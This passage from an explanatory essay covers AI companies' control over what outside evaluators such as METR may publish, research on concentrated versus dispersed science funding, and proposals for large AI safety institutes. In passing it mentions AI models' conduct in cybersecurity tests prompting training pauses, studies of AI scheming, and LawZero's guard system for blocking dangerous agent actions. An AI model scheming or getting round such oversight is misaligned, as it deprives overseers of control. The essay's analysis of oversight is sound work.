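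In October Reuters reported that the companies' private demands did not match their public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of the sources said the companies were considering having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

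Both measures would reduce leaks, but they would also weaken the evaluators. Employees may speak less frankly to an outsider when a colleague is listening. An evaluator who can work at only one company at a time has no other company to evaluate right away if that one ends the arrangement, and is less able to compare companies' safeguards.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not accurately reflect all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already changed by 8 October.

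Anthropic has a practical reason to treat new evaluators differently, since it doesn't yet know whether they can keep secrets. But this means a new evaluator has to earn its freedom from the company it is judging. Its first reports are a trial period, and if it offends Anthropic during that time, it may never get to the stage where it no longer needs approval.

OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The August report fits that description, but two others do not. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post on the June evaluation, and the evaluators behind the monitoring review published two weeks later could not disclose redactions on their own. Both had begun before OpenAI made its promise in September, so they don't show that it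 broke its word, but they do show that its practice had been less standard than it suggested.

The negotiations were also taking place just after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says he was dismissed over his communications with METR. An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk, and a contract with the evaluator does not protect those employees.

Anthropic and METR reached a more favourable agreement by 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can make only limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged information and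 certain details of model architecture.

These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues had proposed, and much narrower than the right to remove "any non-public information". The November assessment did not test them, because METR had begun that work in August under an earlier agreement. The phrase "such as" also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic could still remove, for example, the staff surveys and progress data that it cut from the November report. METR has gained a great deal of freedom to publish, but Anthropic can presumably still decline to renew the arrangement.

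### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

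The risk of speeding up AI development is a better reason for keeping research private than most companies have. If faster development is dangerous, a detailed description of how to achieve it is dangerous too, and a safety institute should not want to publish it. Tobacco companies could not have claimed that publishing their studies would cause more cancer. But the same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's profits. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

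Evaluators can leak secrets unintentionally. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An organisation with employee-level access to several companies would be an attractive target, so the companies' concern about leaks is not just an excuse for control.

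Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that AI evaluators can do what outsiders already do when they inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her examples show that secrecy and inspection are compatible, but regulators in those industries can refuse to let a product operate. AI evaluators have to persuade companies to give them access, and companies agree partly because they get the right to make redactions.

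When Anthropic published a risk report on its Opus 4.6 model with some parts removed, METR (2026) read the full version and assessed the redactions by four criteria of its own: their scope, the company's stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and the importance of the missing information. By these criteria, the November redactions do well on stated reasons, because Anthropic gave a clear and plausible one, but badly on importance, because METR says that much of the missing evidence was central to its conclusions.

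The balance depends partly on what Anthropic let METR say. It did not stop METR from publishing an alarming conclusion or criticising Anthropic's account. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report that month, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". The redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, but they seem to have hidden the evidence much more than the conclusions.

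Anthropic's argument about rivals applies much less to a confidential reading by someone else than to publication. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having despite them, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Another evaluator with similar security could also read it. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about what it meant, so a second team could reach a noticeably different estimate from the same 100 pages.

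## Whether science does better with concentrated or dispersed research

A second team of evaluators could check METR's conclusions, but a donor who funds that team has less money to give METR. Science funders have faced the same choice for decades, and researchers have studied the results, mostly in biology and medicine.

### Money, people and decisions

Research can be concentrated in three ways. A few scientists or organisations may receive most of the money, many researchers may work in one place, or a few people may decide what everyone else studies. These often go together, but they don't have to.

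| Arrangement | Money | People | Who decides what to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US medical research grants | Many modest grants from one large agency | Spread across universities | Scientists propose projects and review panels choose among them |
| Howard Hughes investigators | Large awards to a small number of scientists | Spread across universities | Each scientist |
| Janelia, a Howard Hughes research campus | One funder | In one place | Group leaders, within areas the institute has chosen |
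| Focused research organisation | One large, temporary budget | In one team | Founders and funders, at the start |

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, combines concentrated funding with dispersed judgement. Many governments share the cost of one machine, but two rival collaborations built separate general-purpose detectors and analyse their own data. Each could therefore check the other's result when they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

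Research funding can also become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that a small elite of scientists and a narrow set of topics received much of Denmark's research money. They suggest that this happened because funders had overlapping priorities, used similar standards of excellence and did not coordinate. Having several funders therefore adds little diversity if they all favor the same applicants.

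### What concentration can buy

Some experiments are so expensive that only a single huge collaboration can carry them out. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* gives the Large Hadron Collider and the search for dark energy as examples.

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers and collected several other arguments for concentration. Large, stable grants let scientists take risks and attract good colleagues. A funder that makes fewer awards also has fewer applications to review. Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz, cited in the review, go further and argue that a few scientists produce a very large share of the important work and should receive a similar share of the money, but that funders dislike inequality too much to allow it. A study of Japanese university researchers in the same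 review found instead that money was distributed more unequally than publications.

The strongest evidence for long, secure funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit that commits almost $700 million a year to biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared the institute's investigators with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

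A typical NIH grant pays for a specific project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, by contrast, chooses "people, not projects". It usually appoints scientists for five years, is lenient at the first review and keeps paying for two years if it decides not to renew. The scientists stay at their universities and can drop an unpromising line of work without asking anyone.

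Mario Capecchi's experience shows how strict project review can discourage valuable research. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put most of his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result.

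Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Removing people with no good match in the other group left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

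By the study's preferred estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which suggests they were taking bigger risks. Their topics were newer and differed more from their earlier work.

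The two groups produced about the same number of papers for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that reviewed them after three years would have seen no benefit from its funding.

Howard Hughes did not choose its investigators at random, so the comparison may not account for some quality that the selection panel noticed. The investigators also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH scientists. Azoulay and colleagues therefore can't say that the program made scientists more productive for the money. They also warn that the program might not work for less exceptional scientists, and that its detailed feedback would be hard to provide to many more people.

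A funder can make its awards longer without concentrating its money on fewer scientists. Suppose it supports 300 scientists at a time. With three-year awards it makes 100 new awards a year, and with five-year awards it makes 60, but each scientist's annual budget is the same either way. The Howard Hughes results are therefore better evidence for long-term funding with few conditions than for giving more money to fewer people.

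The study comes closer to measuring independence than most work on research funding, because the investigators were free to change their topics and did. But it did not examine whether they could publish something their funder disliked. Their funding was also not permanent. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the remaining ones at the second, so about 61 in 100 investigators would pass both.

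### Institutes that hire the scientists

In 2006 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute opened Janelia, where it employs scientists directly. They work in small groups that share workshops and instruments. The institute pays for their research, so they don't spend months applying for grants. Larger project teams take on work that no single group could manage, such as mapping the connections in a fruit fly's brain.

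Janelia's scientists depend on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute more than its university-based investigators do. An investigator who loses a Howard Hughes appointment normally still has a university post and can apply to the NIH. Janelia does not offer tenure, and a group leader who has to leave loses both the job and the laboratory. Freeing scientists from grant applications can therefore make them more dependent on one employer.

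Adam Marblestone, Samuel Rodriques and others proposed focused research organisations around 2020 as temporary organisations for projects too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company, such as building a tool or dataset that a whole field could use. A typical one has a full-time team, a budget of tens of millions of dollars and about five years to reach a specific goal. The nonprofit Convergent Research has launched several. One of the first, E11 Bio, develops technology for mapping brains.

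Focused research organisations free their staff from grant cycles, but the staff still work to a plan, with a goal that the founders and funder agree on in advance. A scientist who becomes more interested in another question may have to leave to pursue it. This structure suits a project with a clear target better than a search for unexpected problems. These organisations are still too new and too few for a comparison like the one with the Howard Hughes investigators.

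### Returns to larger grants

If doubling a scientist's grant more than doubles the results, a funder should make a few large grants. If it less than doubles them, the funder gets more from many small ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested this with 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They described the relationship with an equation:

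*I* = *aF*ᵇ

Here *I* is a researcher's scientific impact, *F* is funding, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. When *b* is below 1, each extra dollar adds less impact than the one before.

For the number of papers published, *b* was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology, and 0.84 in chemistry. At 0.4, doubling one researcher's grant goes with about 32 percent more papers, while giving the same money to a second, similar researcher would bring 100 percent more. For citations, *b* was statistically indistinguishable from 1 in all three fields, with an estimate of 1.14 in chemistry, so the data do not rule out constant returns.

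Some funders care more about a few great discoveries than about the total. Fortin and Currie therefore compared one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who had average funding. The better-funded researcher's best paper would attract 58 percent more citations than the best paper by a single researcher with average funding. But it would attract 14 percent fewer on average than the pair's best paper, because funding two people gives two chances at a highly cited paper. The pair would also produce 20 percent more highly cited papers.

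Funding explained at most 28 percent of the differences in impact between researchers. Researchers whose grants grew did not predictably do better afterwards, which also suggests that review panels were poor at identifying who would excel.

Fortin and Currie did not study randomly assigned grants, and they counted publications and citations but not patents or the training of students. The Canadian grants were also all far below the $700,000 a year at which an earlier analysis found that American medical researchers' output stopped rising. A study of small grants to individuals can't show what happens when a donor gives an institute tens of millions of dollars.

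The review by Aagaard and colleagues covers a wider range of grants. Of its 19 studies of grant size and scientific performance, 17 found a negative relationship, no clear relationship, or returns that levelled off or diminished above some point. The other two found better results with larger grants but did not check whether the benefit tailed off.

The point at which more funding brings diminishing returns varied widely between studies. Among laboratories funded by one American institute for basic medical research, those with more than about $750,000 produced fewer papers than those with somewhat less. In a study of mental health research, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million per grant. Prestigious research chairs in South Africa modestly raised their holders' output, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much as it did for comparable researchers without a chair.

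Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, so diminishing returns don't make the smallest grants best. Several studies in their review favoured groups of about five to eight people. Aagaard and colleagues think most countries have moved too far towards concentration.

Their evidence is less decisive than a score of 17 to two suggests. More than half of the 92 papers concern the United States or Canada, almost half deal with medicine, and 28 are opinion pieces. Most of the studies measured performance by publications or citations, which can undervalue unusual work. Aagaard and colleagues also deliberately left out research on concentration among institutions, so their review is about how much money to give a scientist or a group. A funder could follow its advice by supporting many small groups within one large institute.

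None of these grant studies measured independence. In almost all of them, a scientist who published twice as many papers on safe topics would count as a success, even if a funder had discouraged all work on risky topics.

### Small teams and large ones

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, looked at the kind of work that teams produce. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Their measure of disruption depends on how later work cites a paper:

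*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ᵢ counts later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ counts those that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *n*ₖ counts those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A paper scores close to 1 if later works mostly cite it instead of its references, and close to −1 if they mostly cite it together with them.

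Wu and colleagues found that 8.6 percent of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with only 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Yet ten-person teams were 50 percent more likely than average to write a very highly cited paper. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions and large teams to develop them, so science needs both. The pattern held when they compared papers by the same people in teams of different sizes. It did not hold consistently in engineering or computer science, perhaps because their database left out conference papers.

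In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the measure had produced most of this result. Large teams cite more references, and a longer list lowers *D* almost automatically. Suppose 10 later papers cite a study. Six of them cite none of its references, four cite at least one, and 10 other papers cite its references but not the study. Its *D* is (6 − 4) / 20, or 0.1. If the study had also listed a popular paper that two of the six cite, and that 30 further papers cite without citing the study, its *D* would be (4 − 6) / 50, or −0.04, although the study would be no less original.

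Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers by small and large teams had similar numbers of them. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose with team size under their new measure, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had also led the original study. They point out that the new measure gives obscure references as much weight as famous ones. Since few people cite the obscure ones, almost any well-known paper looks disruptive beside them. The old measure classed 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new one classed 106 of those 107 as disruptive. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than single authors to produce work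 that strongly develops existing ideas.

That last test addresses only part of the criticism, because it does not show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. For now, the team-size findings are a weak basis for deciding how to fund science. They are also about the number of authors on a paper, which can be small even at a very large institute.

### When a star dies

A dominant scientist can discourage competitors without having any formal power over them. To study this, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to fields of biology and medicine after a leading scientist died early. Early deaths suit this kind of study because their timing has little to do with the state of the field.

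The working-paper version covers 452 such deaths. Afterwards, the dead scientists' collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with them published 8.6 percent more on average. Many of these outsiders were new to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader who is still alive. They found intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, and outsiders moved only into fields less hostile to outside ideas. Some fields stayed closed even after the leader died, presumably because the leader's allies remained.

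This study bears more directly on independence than the other studies of scientific careers described here, because it concerns people who avoided a question while a powerful person had a stake in the answer. But it measured their publications, not their reasons, and some may have stayed away because the star was already solving the important problems. The study is also limited to individual scientists in the life sciences. An institute can dominate a field for longer than a person, since it replaces staff who die or retire, but researchers can't observe its effect in the same way unless it closes.

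### Dividing researchers between approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why a field may need people to work on an approach that most of its researchers consider inferior. If every scientist chooses the most promising approach, they will all choose the same one. The community would often do better if some of them tried something else, because the hundredth person on one approach usually adds less than the first person on another.

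Suppose 100 researchers can work on approach A or approach B. If *n* people work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). B is half as promising and succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). The numbers are invented, and whether one approach works has no bearing on the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *P*ₐ)(1 − *P*ᵦ)

Here *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the chances that A and B succeed.

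| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Moving 40 people from A to B lowers A's chance of success by only 0.03, because A already has more people than it can use well, and it gives B a 0.26 chance. The split also protects against bad judgement. If a funder wrongly thought B was the better approach, putting everyone on B would give the field a 0.30 chance of success, while putting 60 people on B and the rest on A would give it a 0.66 chance.

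With these formulas, however, a field of 25 or fewer researchers does best by putting them all on A. With ten people, for example, an even split lowers the chance of success from 0.24 to 0.19. The benefit of splitting also depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. If B could succeed only when A did, the 60–40 split would give a 0.57 chance, which is worse than putting everyone on A.

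Kitcher argued that scientists' desire for credit can produce a good division of researchers among approaches without a planner. Suppose each successful approach earns an equal prize, which the people working on it share. Researchers would then avoid a crowded approach even if it was more likely to succeed. In the example, they would settle at about 72 on A and 28 on B, which still gives a 0.68 chance of success. Competition for credit does nearly as well as a planner with perfect information, which real funders never have.

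A single institute could also choose the 60–40 split, so gathering researchers in one place doesn't have to reduce variety. The danger comes from concentrating decisions, because a director convinced that A is right has little reason to keep funding B. Separate funders protect B only if they disagree, and the Danish study suggests they often don't.

### How closely researchers should communicate

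Kitcher assumes that researchers know the chances of success. The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked what happens when they have to learn them from one another. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he used a computer model similar to Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, but without a company. Scientists again use whichever of two treatments looks better to them. The new one is actually slightly better. Each scientist sees their own results and those of the scientists they are connected to.

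In the model, communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results learned faster but more often settled on the worse treatment. When the new treatment did badly early on by chance, everyone saw the results at once and gave it up, so nobody produced the evidence that would have changed their minds. When the scientists were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, word of early failures spread slowly, and some kept using the new treatment long enough to discover that it was better.

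Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), gives a real example. In 1954 a study that used a poor method for detecting bacteria found none in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and most doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can provide the same protection as limited communication, because they keep testing an idea after others have given up. Having both can be harmful, since the community may then take far too long to agree.

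Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested Zollman's 2007 result under a wider range of assumptions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few scientists, small studies and treatments that were almost equally good. When they made the problem easier, fully connected communities were about as reliable and still faster. They concluded that Zollman's result is a poor reason to restrict communication between real scientists. Larger studies, which Weatherall and colleagues recommended as a defence against propagandists, are a safer remedy than restricting communication.

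Both sides modelled who sees whose results, not who employs whom. Scientists at ten institutes who share everything immediately are as closely connected as colleagues in one building. The models also include nobody who wants to hide a result, so they can't show whether one institute or ten would better resist a sponsor who wanted to hide one. They do suggest that even a large institute could reduce the risk of a shared mistake by letting a team with its own budget keep testing an idea that everyone else has abandoned.

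## The case for a few large AI safety institutes, and the case against

Studies of other sciences can't settle whether AI safety research should be concentrated, partly because few other scientists depend on a handful of companies for what they study. That dependence is the main reason some people want a few large institutes outside the companies. In an open letter in October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He had founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025, and hoped that some of them would join it or institutes like it.

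The argument for consolidation has four premises:

1. Commercial pressure distorts safety research inside AI companies.
2. A large institute can afford computing power and competitive pay, and can bargain with the companies.
3. An institute with its own governance has no product to protect.
4. These gains outweigh what researchers lose by leaving the companies.

Only the claim about money and bargaining favours large institutes. The rest of the argument would support ten small ones equally well.

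### Leaving the companies

Two researchers who left Anthropic in late summer 2026 support the claim about commercial pressure. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who was about to join METR, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Jacob Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

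If they are right, much of the damage is that companies leave research undone. An outside institute could do some of that research, but it can't make up for a company that does too little to make its own model safe, because only the company can change that model.

Researchers who leave also give up influence. Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition for ways to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps, partly in response to the petition, to pause training while they investigated what their models had done in cybersecurity tests. The incidents gave the companies another strong reason to pause, and both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. Even so, a company probably takes more notice of staff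 it can't easily replace than of an institute's open letter.

How much access a researcher loses depends on where they go. Some of METR's staff now have employee-level access to Anthropic. A researcher who joins an institute that builds its own AI would probably see much less of the companies' work.

### What size can buy

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that a public institute would need €31.5 billion over three years to match the companies (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, *CERN for AI*, 2024). Of that, €13 billion would buy 200,000 advanced chips, €14 billion would cover networking, buildings, energy and other operations, and €4.5 billion would pay for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each a year.

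LawZero is far from that scale, although it is rich for an independent institute. In September 2026 it announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million, or about €185 million (LawZero, 2026). The full amount would support about 1,200 chips at the overall cost per chip in Juijn and colleagues' budget, €157,500 over three years. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that LawZero wants to hire 200 people. If it spent the money on them instead, at €500,000 each a year, the funds would run out in less than two years and leave nothing for computers. Chip prices have changed since 2024, and many researchers would accept lower pay from a nonprofit, but neither is likely to close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

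Much safety research needs far less computing power than AI companies have. Reading a company's records depends more on skilled people than on chips, and researchers can study many questions using models that anyone can download. An institute needs computing power on the companies' scale mainly if it wants to train a frontier model itself.

Size also gives an evaluator bargaining power, because a company that turns down the largest one has fewer credible alternatives. But smaller evaluators can get some of the same power without sharing a budget or a director if they agree on minimum terms, as several have done with the AEF-1 standard.

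### A CERN for AI

People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" to describe several quite different projects. The phrase refers to the laboratory CERN, where many governments pay for the Large Hadron Collider.

Juijn and colleagues propose an institute with one main research centre and up to five computing sites. It would run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy, because companies tend to copy one another's strategies. They accept that a decentralised institute might allow more diverse opinions and more experimentation, but they prefer a single centre because skilled people are scarce and learn from working near each other.

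*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to AI companies' models. It also warns that the project could draw safety researchers away from those companies.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, would go much further. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a coalition of countries and companies that would first secure its chips and data centres, then work out how to make advanced AI safe, and only then build AI well beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, described a version in which one international facility would train all frontier models.

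Brundage argues that the best safety engineer currently helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. A project with a long lead could also stop to fix a problem without a rival overtaking it. He is not certain his plan is right and acknowledges it could become a useless bureaucracy or concentrate power dangerously. To address these risks, he proposes keeping the computers together but spreading the decisions among governments and the public, perhaps including people chosen at random.

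A merger on this scale would leave safety researchers with one dominant employer. A researcher whom OpenAI fires can now look for work at Anthropic, Google or METR. Under Brundage's plan, a researcher who fell out with the project's leaders would have fewer places to go, and none of them would have comparable models.

Public ownership would not remove product pressure either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes an institute under the ultimate control of its member countries, with two independent expert boards to check its direction. But it expects the institute to improve Europe's economic competitiveness "from day one". Companies would contribute money, and the institute would earn more by licensing technology and renting out computing power. A director who has to show economic results could find a warning about the institute's own model almost as unwelcome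 as a company executive would. Juijn and colleagues recognise that companies might push the project to put speed before trustworthiness. They want the institute's leaders to prevent this, but those leaders would depend on some of the same companies for money.

### LawZero and DAIR

LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. According to *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025), its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. Such a system could check an AI agent's planned actions and block dangerous ones.

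LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training with this design is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Training rewards the system for explaining the world accurately, never for what happens after it answers, so it does not reward the system for manipulating people. Delaney and Guest listed safety by design among the gaps in the companies' research, so LawZero is working on something that companies tend to neglect. It has not yet shown that the method works in a system as capable as the best commercial models.

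The Canadian and German governments are now LawZero's most important funders, having promised almost nine-tenths of the money in its two main funding announcements. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish report, gives Canada's share of their grant as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million, so each would provide about half.

BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as saying that its nonprofit structure insulates it from "market and government pressures". The structure protects LawZero from shareholders, but it can't stop a government from withholding money. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised LawZero for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and LawZero will spend part of the grant on computing infrastructure in Canada. There is no evidence that either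 government has interfered with the research, but both have national interests in supporting it, which could put funding at risk if the research stopped serving those interests.

LawZero could also end up competing with the companies. Bengio told The Guardian that a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He now says LawZero plans to raise billions more dollars. A system that capable would be commercially valuable, so OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably refuse to show trade secrets to the people building it. They could also dismiss any criticism LawZero made of their models as coming from a rival.

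Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism's influence on AI research, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google. DAIR is a small nonprofit with foundation grants and researchers in several countries. It studies harms to workers and communities, among other subjects, and doesn't need to train a frontier model. It can therefore pursue questions that AI companies and AI safety's usual donors might not fund, but a small group of critics is unlikely to get a close look at a company's unreleased models.

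### Research companies with investors but few products

Other researchers have left large AI companies to start research companies that sell little or nothing. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 such companies, which were founded over a two-year period and had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had a commercial product or service. Ilya Sutskever founded one of them, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, more than 30 times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero.

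A company without customers has no launch dates to meet and no sales for a critical finding to damage, but its investors still want a return. Safe Superintelligence, for example, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. If investors at that valuation expect 15 percent a year, the company has to be worth about $64 billion after five years, and it will probably have to sell something to get there. The lack of a product therefore postpones commercial pressure, which may be greatest when the company has a powerful system and must decide whether to release it.

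These companies can face competitive pressure even earlier. Sutskever is listed as a supporter of *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes every AI company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nor are these companies necessarily more open, since only slightly more than half of the 29 had published any code.

An institute that set out to train frontier models would face the same costs as today's frontier companies, whose history is discouraging. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019, largely to pay for computing power. Several people who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first product about two years later. Bengio has said he doubts that OpenAI will stay true to its original mission, according to The Decoder. Both companies had unusual structures meant to protect their missions, but they needed more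 money than donors would give them.

### A small and closely connected field

A new institute would recruit mostly from the existing field and so inherit its habits and opinions. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Donors connected with effective altruism also fund much of the training for new researchers. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and Mila's chief executive sits on LawZero's board, according to a January 2026 LawZero announcement.

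Shared donors and friends can make people agree for reasons other than evidence. One dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers by examining the calculations inside it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Some university researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to the subject ignore earlier work and rediscover old methods. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics had joined in anyway for the free pizza, and because students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

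These remarks suggest that money and fashion helped, but they don't show how much. Interpretability also attracted people outside Anthropic's circle for scientific reasons. Juijn and colleagues, for example, recommended it for a European institute because it had produced striking results and needed a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work. That is a good argument for several organisations with separate budgets, since one can change course while the others continue.

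*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about research on AI scheming, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers believed that their chimpanzees could form sentences in sign language, but later analysis suggested that the animals were often copying or responding to their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying scheming also rely too much on anecdotes and are too quick to attribute human motives to AI. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they add that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers and shared the belief that extremely capable AI could arrive soon. They see a continuing risk of "groupthink".

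Summerfield and colleagues still take the danger seriously, and the break-in at Hugging Face has since given some support to the worried researchers' concerns. The break-in shows that a close-knit group can be right about something before most other people, though it doesn't prove that researchers had interpreted every earlier experiment correctly. Summerfield worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, so a researcher with a different kind of employer was able to challenge the group's methods.

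Closeness also saves time. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers but could just message people he knew. Companies and evaluators similarly need to trust each other before they share secrets. Alignment researchers can get detailed criticism much faster on LessWrong, an online forum, than from an academic journal.

That criticism comes mainly from people who already share many assumptions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Putting more of those people in one institute would make their conversations even quicker but give them less reason to talk to anyone else.

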